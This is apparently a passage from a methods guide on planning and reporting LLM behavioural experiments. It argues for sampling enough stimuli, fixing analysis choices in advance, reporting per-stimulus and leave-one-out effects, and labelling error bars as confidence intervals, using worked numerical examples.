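*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million calls to ten models in 23 configurations, but it computes its intervals by resampling the dilemmas, of which there are at most 18. Huang notes that the calls make the estimate for each cell more stable but don't add degrees of freedom. The paper finds that GPT-5.6-Luna leans towards an affirmative verdict in all 15 combinations of option labels and reasoning effort. That rules out an explanation based on one set of labels, but the 15 results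 aren't independent replications because they use the same dilemmas.

### Planning and reporting

The design should depend on the claim. To show that a behaviour exists, a researcher can write one or two careful stimuli and use the budget for samples and controls. To estimate how common or how large the effect is, most of the budget should go into stimuli. A two-sided exact test needs at least six stimuli, but a dozen or more is a better target, and Arawjo's evalstats package requires 15.

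Researchers should fix the stimuli, model version, settings, scoring and main comparison before collecting the data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) shows how much these choices can matter. Cummins used 66 defensible configurations to repeat part of a published study in which a language model simulated survey respondents. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher with only six stimuli has similar freedom if they can swap one after seeing the results. Lin recommends disclosing every prompt variant, including those abandoned during development.

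The report should show the effect for each stimulus. In the experiment on revealing secrets, the published result was a difference between two averages, 2.55 and 3.20. Simonsohn's plot shows that nearly half of the 20 pairs had no such effect, although 11 were individually significant. The plot also shows how much the effects would vary from sampling noise alone. In the running example, six stimuli with the same true effect would typically give measured effects from about 14 to 34 points, but the actual effects range from −2.5 to 80.

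Leaving out one stimulus at a time shows how much the average depends on each.

| Stimulus left out | Mean effect of the other five (points) |
|---|---:|
| A | 12.5 |
| B | 21.5 |
| C | 25.5 |
| D | 26.5 |
| E | 27.5 |
| F | 29.0 |

Without A, the mean effect is about half as large. Readers need to know this, but it is no reason to drop A, which may be the most interesting stimulus in the set. The means are more useful here than p-values, because a two-sided exact test on five stimuli can't reach significance.

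Error bars need a label showing whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) complains that AI companies often plot one standard error either side of the mean, and that readers take this range for near certainty. Such a bar covers the true value about 68% of the time in large samples, and about 64% with six normally distributed effects. In the running example, it would extend 12 points each way, compared with 32 for the 95% t interval.

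The claim should name what the researcher sampled. For the running example, an abstract could say: "Across six hand-written questions, pressured wording raised this model's rate of target answers by 24 percentage points on average. The effects ranged from −2.5 to +80 points, and one question accounted for more than half of the total. For new questions of this kind, the 95% interval for the mean effect runs from −8 to 56 points."
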